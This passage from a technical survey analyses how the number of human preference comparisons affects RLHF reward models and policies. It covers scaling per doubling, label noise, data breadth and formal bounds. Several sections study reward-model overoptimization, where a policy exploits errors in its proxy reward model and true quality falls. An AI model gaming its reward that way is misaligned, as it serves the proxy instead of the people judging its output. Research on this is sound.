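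Collecting more labels from GPT-4 doesn't correct its biases. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports that GPT-4 picks the better response on RewardBench 86.0% of the time, and describes this as a ceiling on the quality of datasets GPT-4 labels. The best model trained on NVIDIA's few thousand human preferences scored 94.1%. If GPT-4 systematically favours its own style, as Wang and colleagues report, another million of its labels will teach a reward model that preference more precisely.

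People guided UltraFeedback's labels indirectly, despite the zero in its human column. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 on human feedback before Cui and colleagues used it as a judge, and it hasn't published how many comparisons that took. Anyone can use such a judge to label data for many other models, so the human feedback behind it should be counted partly towards each of them. UltraFeedback's count of human judgements is zero if it includes only new ones. If it includes everything behind GPT-4, the count is unknown and could exceed the dataset's 340,025 pairs.

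## How much each additional comparison improves the result

A published count of comparisons doesn't show how many the developer could have done without. To estimate that, researchers train the same model on datasets of different sizes and see how much each increase helps. They measure the reward model's accuracy, which is how often it predicts people's choices on comparisons kept out of its training, and the quality of the policy trained on that reward model.

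Much of the evidence concerns reward-model accuracy because it can be measured without training a policy. But users interact only with the policy, and because of overoptimization, a gain in accuracy doesn't guarantee an equal improvement in the policy's behaviour.

### Accuracy per doubling

Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 of their summary comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1% (presumably percentage points), while doubling model size raised it by about 1.8%. At that rate, going from 8,000 to 16,000 comparisons adds as much accuracy as going from 32,000 to 64,000, but the second step takes four times as many new comparisons.

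Anthropic's data showed a similar pattern, which Bai and colleagues describe as roughly log-linear, with reward-model accuracy rising by about the same amount each time the data doubles. They trained each reward model in a single pass through the data, so its accuracy partway through is roughly what a smaller dataset would have achieved. The trend was steadier for helpfulness or red-teaming data alone than for a mixture of the two, and it was more complicated on OpenAI's summarization data.

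For Llama 2, Meta trained reward models of several sizes on comparisons that accumulated in weekly batches. Accuracy was still rising when the comparisons passed a million, which Meta took as a sign that more annotation would help further. Llama 2's 1,418,091 comparisons are about 22 times the summarization project's 64,832, or about four and a half doublings. At 1.1 points per doubling, that increase would add roughly 5 points of accuracy, though the rate for dialogue may differ. Accuracy can keep rising with more data even when each additional comparison adds very little.

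These gains also depend on testing the reward model on the same kind of data it learned from. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) used four public datasets of 30,000 to 200,000 examples: Anthropic's comparisons, UltraFeedback, Chatbot Arena votes and the safety dataset SafeRLHF. More data gave only small improvements on held-out pairs from the same dataset. SafeRLHF had the highest average gain, 2.4% to 4.7% per doubling depending on the model, and models with 7 billion parameters gained less than smaller ones.

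On RewardBench, the public test that NVIDIA also used, adding more data from the same source didn't improve results for most datasets on most tasks, and sometimes made them worse. Shen and colleagues report that 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF beat 140,000 of Anthropic's, presumably on the benchmark's safety tasks, where SafeRLHF was the best source at every size. Doubling a dataset without changing what it covers may therefore improve little beyond the reward model's fit to that dataset.

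### Disagreement limits how high accuracy can go

Suppose 55 out of 100 people prefer response A to response B. A reward model that scores A higher will match a randomly chosen person's label 55% of the time, and no reward model can do better on that pair. Collecting a million more labels would make the estimate of the split more precise, but it would not raise the 55% limit.

Llama 2's reward models came close to this situation on pairs that annotators found hard to tell apart. The table gives each model's accuracy on Meta's test set for that model's goal.

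| How the annotator rated the chosen response | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

Annotators also agreed more often on clear pairs than on close ones, so label noise probably explains much of the decline. Further training may reverse some of it, since the preference in a close pair can depend on a detail that a reward model hasn't yet learned to detect. Meta considered the clear pairs the most important for improving the chat model, and the helpfulness model's accuracy on them was far above its 63.2% average.

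The mix of clear cases and near ties in a test set can easily affect a reward model's accuracy more than additional training data does. If half the pairs were clear cases and half were near ties, a model with Meta's helpfulness figures would average 67.7% accuracy. If only a quarter were clear, it would average 61.2%. That 6.5-point difference equals the gain from about six doublings of the training data at the rate from the summarization project.

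Bai and colleagues saw a similar pattern at Anthropic. Their final reward model picked the preferred response in 74% of test pairs from their initial model, 70% of pairs chosen by rejection sampling and 67% of pairs from models already trained with RLHF. As with Llama 2, better responses were harder to tell apart, and they add that the training data contains fewer examples of them. A developer who keeps collecting comparisons as the policy improves can therefore see accuracy stay flat even though the reward model is getting better.

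Shen and colleagues tested the effect of noise by flipping training labels at random. With 30% flipped, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, and most lost less than a tenth. A model that was right 70% of the time and kept 79% of that accuracy would be right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. Shen and colleagues conclude that accuracy held up until 30% to 40% of the labels were wrong, which is a generous reading of these figures.

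The Bradley–Terry model helps explain why the reward models lost so little accuracy when labels were noisy. If 90% of people prefer A to B and 30% of labels are then flipped, A still gets 66% of the labels (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3). A well-fitted reward model still ranks A first, so its accuracy doesn't change, but the gap between the two scores shrinks from 2.2 to 0.7. Shen and colleagues also found that predicted probabilities moved towards 50% across their datasets as noise increased.

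Noisy labels are a bigger problem when the preference is close. At the same flip rate, a 60–40 preference becomes 54–46, which takes about six times as many labels to distinguish from an even split as 60–40 does, with the same confidence. So a developer with noisy labels may need a much larger dataset to learn fine distinctions, even if a small one is enough for obvious cases.

### What more comparisons do for the policy

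Measuring how data affects the policy requires judging its responses throughout training, and asking people each time would be expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of them. They then optimized the policy against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

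They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, another name for rejection sampling, with the proxy choosing among n responses. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell, even as the proxy's score kept climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the following formulas fit the average gold score:

- best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

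α describes how fast the true score rises at first, and β how strongly overoptimization lowers it. In the best-of-n formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). Halving β would therefore double both the peak gain and the d at which it occurs.

One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 candidates, a small proxy picked "A sponge". From 100, it picked a rambling answer about tornadoes, which it scored nearly four times as high as the sponge but the gold model scored far below the sponge. From 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes that the gold model scored above the sponge. Because results for single questions are erratic, the formulas apply only to averages over many prompts.

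More comparisons raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization. Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for this effect, although the coefficients α and β had changed smoothly with the size of the proxy reward model. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance, and optimizing against them barely raised the gold score. Above that point, all of them improved with more data, and larger ones generally improved faster.

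Training the proxy reward model repeatedly on the same comparisons improved it less than training it on new ones. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686, compared with 0.693 for random guessing. Four passes through the same 2,000 reduced the loss to 0.684 and did not change the gold score. One pass through 8,000 different comparisons reduced the loss to 0.655 and substantially improved the gold score.

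The threshold of 2,000 comparisons is specific to this experiment, which used a broad range of customers' instructions. Christiano and colleagues' robots had needed only 700 in total. Gao and colleagues also report that other internal results contradicted one of their findings, that large proxies need about as many comparisons as small ones to pass the threshold.

Overoptimization also occurs when people, rather than a program, judge the results. Stiennon and colleagues had people compare summaries from policies trained to different degrees against an early reward model. Light training improved the summaries, but heavy training made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement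 learning formula to policies trained directly on preference data, with GPT-4 as the judge.

Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They trained a policy against one model and scored it with both. The two models agreed for roughly the first 150,000 training samples, after which the one used in training gave higher scores. Larger reward models were more robust. The experiment shows that a reward model trained on tens of thousands of human comparisons can still score a policy too highly if the policy trains against it for long enough. It doesn't measure the value of more data, because both halves were the same size.

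#### A second bottleneck after the reward model

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) found a much looser connection between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the model trained with it than Meta had assumed. Meta's assumption was that, other things being equal, a more accurate reward model translates directly into a better chat model. Hou, Du and colleagues trained more than 20 models, with policies of 9 billion to 200 billion parameters, and concentrated on reasoning tasks such as mathematics and programming.

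Hou and colleagues varied the amount of data used to train a reward model on 11,000 mathematics questions. They either sampled 5 to 40 solutions to every question, or kept 40 solutions per question and used between an eighth of the questions and all of them. Increasing either number made the reward model better at picking a good answer from 4 or 64 candidates. For a dataset of a given size, more questions worked better than more solutions to each. For example, five solutions to each of 11,000 questions are more useful than 40 solutions to each of 1,375, although both sets contain 55,000 solutions. The labels recorded whether a solution was correct, which in mathematics doesn't depend on anyone's taste, so the effect might be weaker with preference labels.

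Training a policy with a reward model produced much smaller gains than using the same reward model to pick the best of several answers. Before reinforcement learning, the 9-billion-parameter policy averaged 50.7 on five benchmarks. Training with a reward model of the same size raised the average to 52.3 with four responses per prompt and 53.0 with 16. A 32-billion-parameter reward model raised it to 53.5 and 53.6, respectively. Larger policies also benefited less. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tasks fell from 4.4% for the smallest policy to 1.9% for the largest.

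Hou and colleagues also trained the policy on more than 200,000 prompts. Its reward kept rising, but its results on most reasoning benchmarks levelled off early. The extra prompts came without new human judgements, so the plateau doesn't directly measure the effect of extra comparisons. It does show that a policy can stop improving for reasons that a bigger preference dataset might not fix. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that raising the share of newly collected training data from 10% to 20% or 50% made the policy worse, which the paper attributes to a shortage of good prompts.

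The results differed on AlignBench, a test of how well answers suit users in general. The smaller reward model had a clear advantage there, and training on 16 responses per prompt caused a significant drop. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger reward model may have fitted noise in the human preferences. If so, cleaner labels would have helped the policy more than a bigger reward model did.

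### A formula for the number of comparisons

Gao and colleagues' formulas describe how the gain changes as the policy moves away from its starting point, but they leave open how it changes with the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose a formula that covers both. Let M be the number of comparisons and K the KL budget, the most that the policy may move from its starting point, in nats. The best achievable gain is then roughly proportional to

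√min(log M, K)

If the policy has to stay close to its starting point, more comparisons stop helping beyond some number. Letting it move further helps only when there are enough comparisons, because with too few the policy exploits mistakes in the reward model.

The derivation uses a simplified version of RLHF with a large pool of possible responses. Each response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and is suitable for a given prompt with probability p. When p is high, a comparison made for one prompt is often useful for another. The developer chooses which pairs to compare without knowing the rewards or the future prompts. The policy then takes the labels and a prompt, and picks a suitable response. Its gain is the average reward of its picks minus μ.

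Aouad and colleagues prove that no policy can gain more than

σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The part of the proof that concerns data goes as follows:

1. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The labels carry no information about any other response, so picking one of those gains nothing on average.
2. Of the compared responses, at most 2pM on average suit a given prompt. The best a policy could possibly do is to pick the top one every time.
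3. Let Z be the amount by which that top response beats μ, or zero if nothing beats it. For any positive number t, the average of e^(tZ) is at most (1 + 2pM) · e^(t²σ²/2), because each normally distributed reward contributes e^(t²σ²/2).
4. Taking logarithms and dividing by t shows that the average of Z is at most log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2. Choosing the t that makes this smallest gives σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

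The slow growth comes from the second step. The best response improves very slowly as a developer compares more of them. The best of 10 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The best of 100 is 2.5 above it, the best of 1,000 is 3.2 and the best of 10,000 is 3.9, so each tenfold increase adds less than the one before.

The part about K has the same form because a KL budget also limits how many responses the policy can choose among. K nats are enough to pick the best of about e^K random responses, so 5 nats allow a choice among about 148. If the policy can choose among far more responses than the comparisons can rank, it chooses partly by the reward model's errors. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend a KL budget that grows at the same rate as log(pM).

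They also show that a well-designed dataset can come close to the limit. Their construction ranks about √(2M) responses by comparing every pair. With Llama 2's number of comparisons, that would be 1,684 responses. The gain follows the same formula, with log(p√(2M)) in place of log(1 + 2pM). For large M, the gain is smaller by a factor of at most about √2. When labels are noisy, as in the Bradley–Terry model, the policy can rank responses by their share of wins, and the gain grows in the same way once M is large enough.

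### Testing the formula on up to 300,000 comparisons

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labellers. For each of 1,000 English prompts from Arena 140K, they sampled 600 responses from a small chat model and arranged them in 300 pairs. They trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They tested the proxies on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. They used the proxy to pick the best of N responses, tried many values of N and recorded the highest true gain.

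They then fitted four curves to the gains of ten proxies. Each curve had the form a + b · f(M), with a and b free to vary. R² is the share of the variation that a curve explains, so an R² of 1 is a perfect fit.

| Proxy and method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, clean labels, best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy labels, best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
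| 1.7 billion, noisy labels, best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion, clean labels, tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

In the noisy runs, 33.6% of the labels differed from the clean ones. Tilting replaces best-of-N with a softer choice that gives each response a weight rising exponentially with its score. This approximates what ideal reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would produce.

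The experiment clearly rules out gains that grow in proportion to M or √M. It distinguishes less clearly between √log M and log M. For the smallest proxy, a statistical test found no difference between them, and with noisy labels log M fitted slightly better. For the two larger proxies with clean labels, √log M fitted significantly better. All the plausible curves flatten early, so the choice between them matters mainly for predictions far beyond the data.

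#### From InstructGPT's count to Llama 2's

Assume that K isn't the limit and that every comparison is useful for every prompt (p = 1). Going from InstructGPT's 33,207 items to Llama 2's 1,418,091 comparisons raises log M from 10.41 to 14.16. The predicted gain rises by the square root of the ratio:

√(14.16 / 10.41) ≈ 1.17

By this estimate, 43 times as many comparisons produce 17% more gain, or 16% using the exact bound, which has 1 + 2M inside the logarithm. But each InstructGPT item was a ranking, so it is fairer to start from the number of pairs. The predicted increase is 8% starting from 199,242 pairs and under 1% starting from 1,195,452.

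These percentages depend heavily on the assumption that the gain is exactly proportional to √log M. The fitted curves also include the constant a, so the experiment supports the shape of the curve but not the ratio between two points on it. If the gain were zero at 2,000 comparisons, roughly where Gao and colleagues' proxies began to learn anything, the 43-fold increase would multiply the gain by 2.1 on a curve of the same shape.

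The fall in the value of each label does not depend on that constant. Under the formula, going from 1,000 to 2,000 comparisons adds 0.129 to √log M, and going from 709,000 to 1,418,000 adds 0.093. The second doubling adds a similar amount but takes 709 times as many labels, so the average label in the first doubling adds almost 1,000 times as much as one in the second.

Full sharing is also an optimistic assumption, and the experiment gives a reason to doubt it. Choosing the best of 8,192 responses corresponds to a KL budget, K, of 8.0 nats. With p = 1, K would become the limit at about 1,500 comparisons and the upper bound would stop rising, yet the measured gains kept growing up to 300,000. Either the proxies learned much less from their labels than the bound allows, or p was below about 0.5%. Extra comparisons are worth more when they carry over less well from prompt to prompt. With p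 at 0.5%, the predicted gain becomes 1.28 times as large when the number of comparisons rises from 33,207 to 1,418,091.

#### Where the formula may not hold

A single 70-billion-parameter judge applies one standard. Randomly flipping labels imitates careless labelling, but not groups of people who want different things or labellers who systematically reward the wrong quality, as those in Ziegler and colleagues' summarization project did. Gao and colleagues likewise note that their own experiment doesn't cover the gap between what labels record and what people intend.

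The 2026 experiment didn't train a policy either. It used the proxies to select or reweight responses that an unchanged model had already written. Hou and colleagues found that, with the same reward model, reinforcement learning gains much less than this kind of selection, so the real benefit of more comparisons could be smaller than the experiment measured. It could also be larger if extra labels mainly prevent reward-model exploits that emerge during reinforcement learning.

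The derivation also assumes that rewards are normally distributed. On four test prompts, Aouad and colleagues found that the scores had a longer tail at the low end, with skewness between −0.75 and −0.22. The curve still fitted well, but on a task where rare responses are far better than the rest, a wider search would improve the result more than the formula predicts.

Finally, they enlarged the dataset from two prompts to 1,000, with 300 pairs for each prompt. The number of comparisons and the range of situations grew together, so the curve can't show how much each contributed.

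### Why developers collect more than steering requires

A developer will normally keep buying comparisons until the next batch is no longer worth its price. How many it buys depends on its budget, the price of labels and the value of a slightly better product. Because returns flatten slowly, a rich developer can keep buying for a long time and still see some improvement from every batch. Lambert estimates that Llama 2's preference data cost $8 million to $25 million, which would put the last doubling at $4 million to $12.5 million. At the rate from the summarization project, that doubling would have raised the reward model's accuracy by about one percentage point. A company that hoped to replace ChatGPT could reasonably have thought the gain worth the price, even if a tenth of the data had already made the model follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests.

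To find out how much feedback steering needs, someone would have to define an acceptable standard of behaviour and then find the smallest dataset that reaches it. Ziegler and colleagues came close when they trained models to write cheerful stories using several different numbers of labels. Meta's published accuracy curve doesn't answer the question for Llama 2, because it shows the accuracy of the reward model, not how an otherwise identical chat model would have behaved with 10,000 or 100,000 comparisons. As an easy step towards an answer, Shen and colleagues suggest that anyone who releases a preference dataset report how much the full dataset improves on 10% to 25% of it.

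Averages can also hide gains that matter. Most test prompts are ordinary, so a batch of comparisons that stops a chatbot from giving dangerous advice in one conversation out of 10,000 would hardly change its average score. If the last few hundred thousand comparisons for Llama 2 mostly fixed failures like that, they may have been part of the steering. The published curves average over all the test pairs, so they don't show whether this happened.

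## Whether broader behaviour requires more comparisons

More labels on the same kind of prompt bring diminishing gains. Labels on a new kind of task could help much more, or hardly at all, depending on how much of what the reward model has already learned carries over. If little carries over, the number of comparisons has to grow in step with the range of behaviour, but if most of it does, a developer can widen that range considerably with nearly the same number.

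### Two models of the budget

The simpler model treats every task as separate, so T tasks with m labels each need T × m labels. The 2017 Atari experiments used 5,500 labels per game. At that rate, seven games need 38,500 labels and a thousand tasks would need 5.5 million.

The other model assumes that tasks share structure. Suppose the reward of a response is a weighted sum of d features, such as whether it answers the question, whether its facts are right and how long it is:

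reward = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … + θ_dφ_d

Each φ measures one feature, and each θ is the weight people give it. If the reward model can already measure the features, the comparisons only have to settle the d weights. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse this case under the Bradley–Terry model. They show that after n comparisons, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the fitted weights is no more than

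C √((d + log(1/δ)) / n)

where C depends on how large the rewards can get. The error counts only to the extent that it affects the pairs people compared. Roughly speaking, each weight adds 1/n to the squared error, so d weights add d/n, and the error is the square root of that. The δ term matters little. For 99% certainty it is 4.6, about the same as having five more features.

The number of comparisons must therefore grow in proportion to the number of features to keep the error constant, however many tasks there are. Halving the error requires four times as many comparisons.

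Suppose one task has 20 features and takes 5,500 labels, or 275 per feature. The table shows the number of labels needed for more tasks under three assumptions about sharing.

| Tasks | Nothing shared | 18 of each task's 20 features shared | All features from a pool of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,500 | 5,500 | 5,500 |
| 7 | 38,500 | 8,800 | Up to 27,500 |
| 100 | 550,000 | 59,950 | Up to 27,500 |
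| 1,000 | 5,500,000 | 554,950 | Up to 27,500 |

The middle column is probably the most realistic. With two new features per task, the budget still ends up growing linearly with the number of tasks, but ten times more slowly than in the first column. It stops growing only if new tasks eventually bring no new features. When every task has its own features, d is the number of tasks times the number of features in each, and the formula reduces to the per-task model in the first column.

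The total number of comparisons isn't enough to tell how broad a learner's behaviour is, because the number needed also depends on the error allowed. Llama 2 used nearly nine times as many comparisons as Anthropic's assistant. By the formula, this would be enough for about nine times as many features at the same error, or the same features at about a third of the error.

#### Rare situations

Broader behaviour can require more comparisons even when the number of features stays the same, because the comparisons have to cover every feature that matters. If a feature differs between the two responses in only one comparison out of 1,000, the reward model has to learn its weight from a thousandth of the data. At that rate, Llama 2's dataset would contain about 1,400 such comparisons, and InstructGPT's about 33 such rankings. A developer who samples prompts at random would therefore have to collect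 about 1,000 comparisons for each one that involves the rare feature.

Zhu and colleagues show that more comparisons may not be enough when the data cover some responses thinly. They construct a problem with four possible responses in which a policy that picks the top-scoring one falls short of the best by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons the reward model learns from. If the policy instead marks down responses unlike those in the data, its shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. They see the usual penalty for straying from the starting policy as a rough version of the same approach.

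The result depends on the features being fixed and on people's preferences adding up in this way. OpenAI trained the whole reward model for InstructGPT, including its features, so d can't be read directly from a real system. The result is more useful for reasoning about how the number of comparisons needed grows than for calculating that number.

### Testing the per-task model on the record

The 38,500 human comparisons used for seven Atari games outnumber the 33,207 ranked prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model. By raw counts, InstructGPT needed less feedback despite its far broader behaviour, so the per-task model looks wrong.

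A ranking holds more information than a choice between two clips. InstructGPT's total is 5 to 31 times that of the seven games when measured in pairs, but at most 4 to 16 times when measured in bits. If each of InstructGPT's ten categories counts as one task, the upper limit is between 15,200 and 61,300 bits per task, compared with 5,500 for a game. Counted this way, the per-task model still holds, but with more feedback per task.

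But a category such as "brainstorming" includes many different tasks, and the model fits much worse when tasks are divided more finely. The 10,681 pairs in NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 span about 1,000 topics, or roughly 11 pairs per topic. The smallest number of human comparisons used to teach a robot a task, 50 for a backflip, is nearly five times that. Yet the reward model trained on HelpSteer2 chose the better response 88.8% of the time on RewardBench. Eleven pairs on, say, gardening can't teach a network much about gardening, so nearly everything it used must have come from other topics or from earlier training.

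The experimental setup also explains part of the contrast between Atari and InstructGPT, since each Atari game in the 2017 work had its own reward model, which couldn't use labels from other games.

### What pretraining supplies

In the shared-structure model, pretraining supplies the features and the labels determine their weights. A network that learns Atari from raw pixels must learn from the comparisons both what a diver or a submarine looks like and that rescuing divers is good. A language model has already been trained on many arguments, recipes and apologies, and can tell a rude answer from a polite one before it is trained on any comparisons. Meta started its reward models from its chat models so that they would have the same knowledge as the policy.

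The last layer of a large language model typically outputs thousands of numbers, each a potential feature. Zhu and colleagues suggest that sensible prompts and responses occupy only a small part of the space these numbers define. If so, the labels may need to determine far fewer weights than the network's size suggests.

Anthropic added a stage called preference model pretraining after ordinary language training and before training on its own workers' comparisons. In this stage, it trained the reward models for its 2022 assistant on pairs of texts from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, where votes or edits indicate which text people thought better. Anthropic aimed to teach the models what a good answer generally looks like, so that it would need fewer of the expensive comparisons from workers.

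This weakens the case that language models need little feedback per task. Anthropic's total of 162,000 leaves out forum votes, which are also human judgements. Pretraining text is also full of people praising, correcting and complaining about one another's writing. Language models therefore seem to need less new feedback partly because people had already given some for free. A developer working on something with no such record, like a new kind of robot, couldn't rely on this.

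### How many things people want from an answer

If the comparison budget grows with the number of features, it would help to know how many there are. Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) tried to count them in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, using votes from Chatbot Arena. They started with 33,000 conversations and kept the 18,319 that were in English, had a single turn and did not end in a tie. For each, they gave GPT-4o the question, both responses and the visitor's choice, and asked for the likely reasons for that choice.

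This produced 4,469 differently worded preferences. GPT-4o then grouped similar ones into 230 categories, and the researchers kept the 21 that appeared in at least 1% of the conversations. The most common were clarity (48% of conversations), thoroughness (39%), accuracy (29%), conciseness (15%) and relevance (15%). Most conversations had two preferences.

To check the result, the researchers asked 50 people to explain 20 choices each by picking from a list that included GPT-4o's reason, reasons from other conversations and "other". The participants chose GPT-4o's reason about 70% of the time and "other" about 8% of the time.

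According to the abstract, the 21 categories capture more than 89% of the variation in preferences between individuals. In the body of the paper, the same figure is the share of the 4,469 extracted preferences that fall into the 21 categories. The second claim is much weaker, because fitting most preferences into a few categories doesn't show that the categories predict anyone's choices.

The formula also requires the categories to be independent, and the 21 categories are not. Clarity and conciseness often occur together, while thoroughness tends to make a response less concise. The prompt asked GPT-4o for "stylistic" reasons, so it probably gave fewer reasons about substance. The 1% rule excludes rare concerns by design. It would exclude a preference for not helping someone make a weapon if that preference came up in one conversation out of 200, though a developer might care about it more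 than about any of the 21.

The weights also differ by subject. People asking about computing cared about accuracy and conciseness and hardly ever about humour, whereas humour and originality counted for more in the arts. Vodrahalli and colleagues sorted the conversations into 21 topics, so giving each of the 21 preferences a separate weight in each topic would require 441 weights. At an illustrative 275 labels per feature, that would take 121,275 labels, compared with 5,775 for 21 weights that apply to every topic. Published label counts for assistants are mostly above the lower figure, and several are close to or above the higher one, but nobody has measured the number of labels needed per feature, so the match is weak evidence.

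One of their experiments comes closer to measuring how many comparisons a single feature needs. They trained two small chat models only on comparisons decided by a given preference, keeping half of each subset for testing. Conciseness was the deciding preference in 15.3% of the conversations, so the training half would have held about 1,400 comparisons. Training on these made responses 60% shorter. That number of comparisons is in the same range as the 900 labels for a robot's backflip, and it fits the idea that one narrow change takes about a thousand labels whatever the learner. But training produced a significant improvement on only about 40% of the preferences. The researchers suspect that the light form of training they used suits style better than accuracy.

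### What helpfulness labels teach about safety

Llama 2's two reward models give a rough measure of how well labels collected for one goal work for another. Meta trained one model mainly on safety comparisons and the other mainly on helpfulness comparisons, then tested both on the same sets by measuring the percentage of people's choices that each predicted.

| Test comparisons | Safety model | Helpfulness model |
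|---|---|---|
| Meta, safety | 64.5 | 62.8 |
| Meta, helpfulness | 56.2 | 63.2 |
| Anthropic, red-teaming | 74.7 | 71.0 |
| Anthropic, helpfulness | 55.4 | 72.0 |
| OpenAI, summaries | 71.7 | 75.5 |
| Stanford, Reddit votes | 65.2 | 80.0 |

On Meta's helpfulness data, the safety model scores 56.2% and the helpfulness model 63.2%. Guessing would give 50%, so the safety model's advantage over guessing is less than half the helpfulness model's. The gap between the models is wider on pairs where annotators called one response significantly better, with the safety model scoring 64.6% and the helpfulness model 80.7%.

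On Meta's safety data, the helpfulness model scores only 1.7 points below the safety model. But the helpfulness model also trained on a good deal of safety data, whereas only a tenth of the safety model's data concerned helpfulness. The small gap may therefore show that a modest share of safety labels is enough, not that none are needed.

Training on labels for one goal can even worsen performance on another, as Anthropic found. SteamSHP-XL, a public reward model that predicts which answer people will find more helpful, got 75.7% of the Reddit comparisons right but only 34.2% of Anthropic's red-teaming comparisons, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

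The weighted sum helps explain this. In ordinary conversations, people prefer the response that does what the user asked, so their labels raise the weight on compliance. For dangerous requests they prefer the response that doesn't comply, and no single weight fits both cases. The reward model also needs a feature for whether the request is dangerous, and a way for that feature to reverse the effect of compliance. It may need few new features when the assistant takes on a new subject, but it will certainly need some when a new goal conflicts with an old one.

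### Experiments with a fixed number of labels

The most direct way to study the effect of breadth is to hold the number of labels constant and vary what they cover. Several groups have done something close to this, though nearly always with labels generated by models.

In *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2024) asked whether a fixed number of annotations should cover more prompts or more responses per prompt. They took Anthropic's comparisons, added up to two responses per prompt from other language models, and used a reward model to rank all the responses. They then trained small models on 24,000 prompts with two responses each, 16,000 with three, or 12,000 with four. Each set contains 48,000 responses, and they count each response as one annotation. Fewer prompts with longer rankings worked better. When a 7-billion-parameter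 model was trained on the full rankings, a second reward model scored it 55.2 with two responses per prompt, 55.9 with three and 57.5 with four.

The budgets are equal only if one counts responses. The 24,000 prompts with two responses give 24,000 pairs, while the 12,000 with four give 72,000, and at most 2.3 times as many bits. Their results also allow a comparison at an equal number of pairs, because they repeated the experiment with smaller sets:

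| 12,000 pairs from | 1.3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000 prompts, two responses each | 52.8 | 54.5 |
| 2,000 prompts, four responses each | 52.5 | 55.9 |

Using six times as many prompts made almost no difference to the smaller model, and the larger model did better with fewer. This suggests that prompts from a single dataset are largely redundant for training. However, the larger model's scores come from a single run. Longer rankings also give the model better answers to imitate, so some of their benefit may not come from preferences.

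Other results favour more prompts. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an open recipe for turning a base language model into an assistant, reports that adding unique prompts improved a policy trained directly on comparisons. Reusing the same prompts with new responses didn't help significantly. Hou and colleagues had likewise found that adding mathematics questions worked better than adding solutions to each question. Part of the disagreement probably comes from how many responses each prompt already had. Going from two responses to four gives a model a lot of new information about a prompt, while going from 5 to 40 is mostly repetition. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports a similar flattening for the comparisons used to test reward models. With a fixed number of comparisons, more responses per prompt made the test better at predicting best-of-n results, but the gains soon levelled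 off. Predictions of reinforcement learning results didn't improve significantly.

More varied prompts may help even when their number stays the same. Song and colleagues measured diversity based on how many different word sequences the prompts contain. Adding generated prompts that overlapped little with the existing ones improved the model more than adding randomly chosen ones. They also report that scores rise linearly with diversity, but they found this partly by varying the size of the training set, so the number and variety of prompts increased together.

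*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) tests sharing more directly, by comparing responses to different prompts. A labeller might have to decide whether an answer about tax is better than a poem. With 40,000 comparisons in each case, reward models trained this way clearly beat those trained on pairs from the same prompt, especially where responses to the same prompt were similar. This fits the finding of Pukdee and colleagues that data are more informative when comparisons connect the options. But the labels came from another reward model, which scores everything on one scale. People may have no such scale, and their answers to such questions could be mostly noise.

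#### Prompts that teach little

Many prompts in a preference dataset may add almost nothing. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) selects the tenth of UltraFeedback's prompts on which predicted preferences vary most between pairs of responses. A policy trained on the labels for those prompts beat one trained on the labels for all the prompts. The policy trained on all of them did not reach its best result until it had used 64.4% of the data. The paper calls these labels human, but GPT-4 made them. The selection depends on how much the responses to a prompt differ, not on the prompt's subject, so the chosen tenth may be just as broad as the whole.

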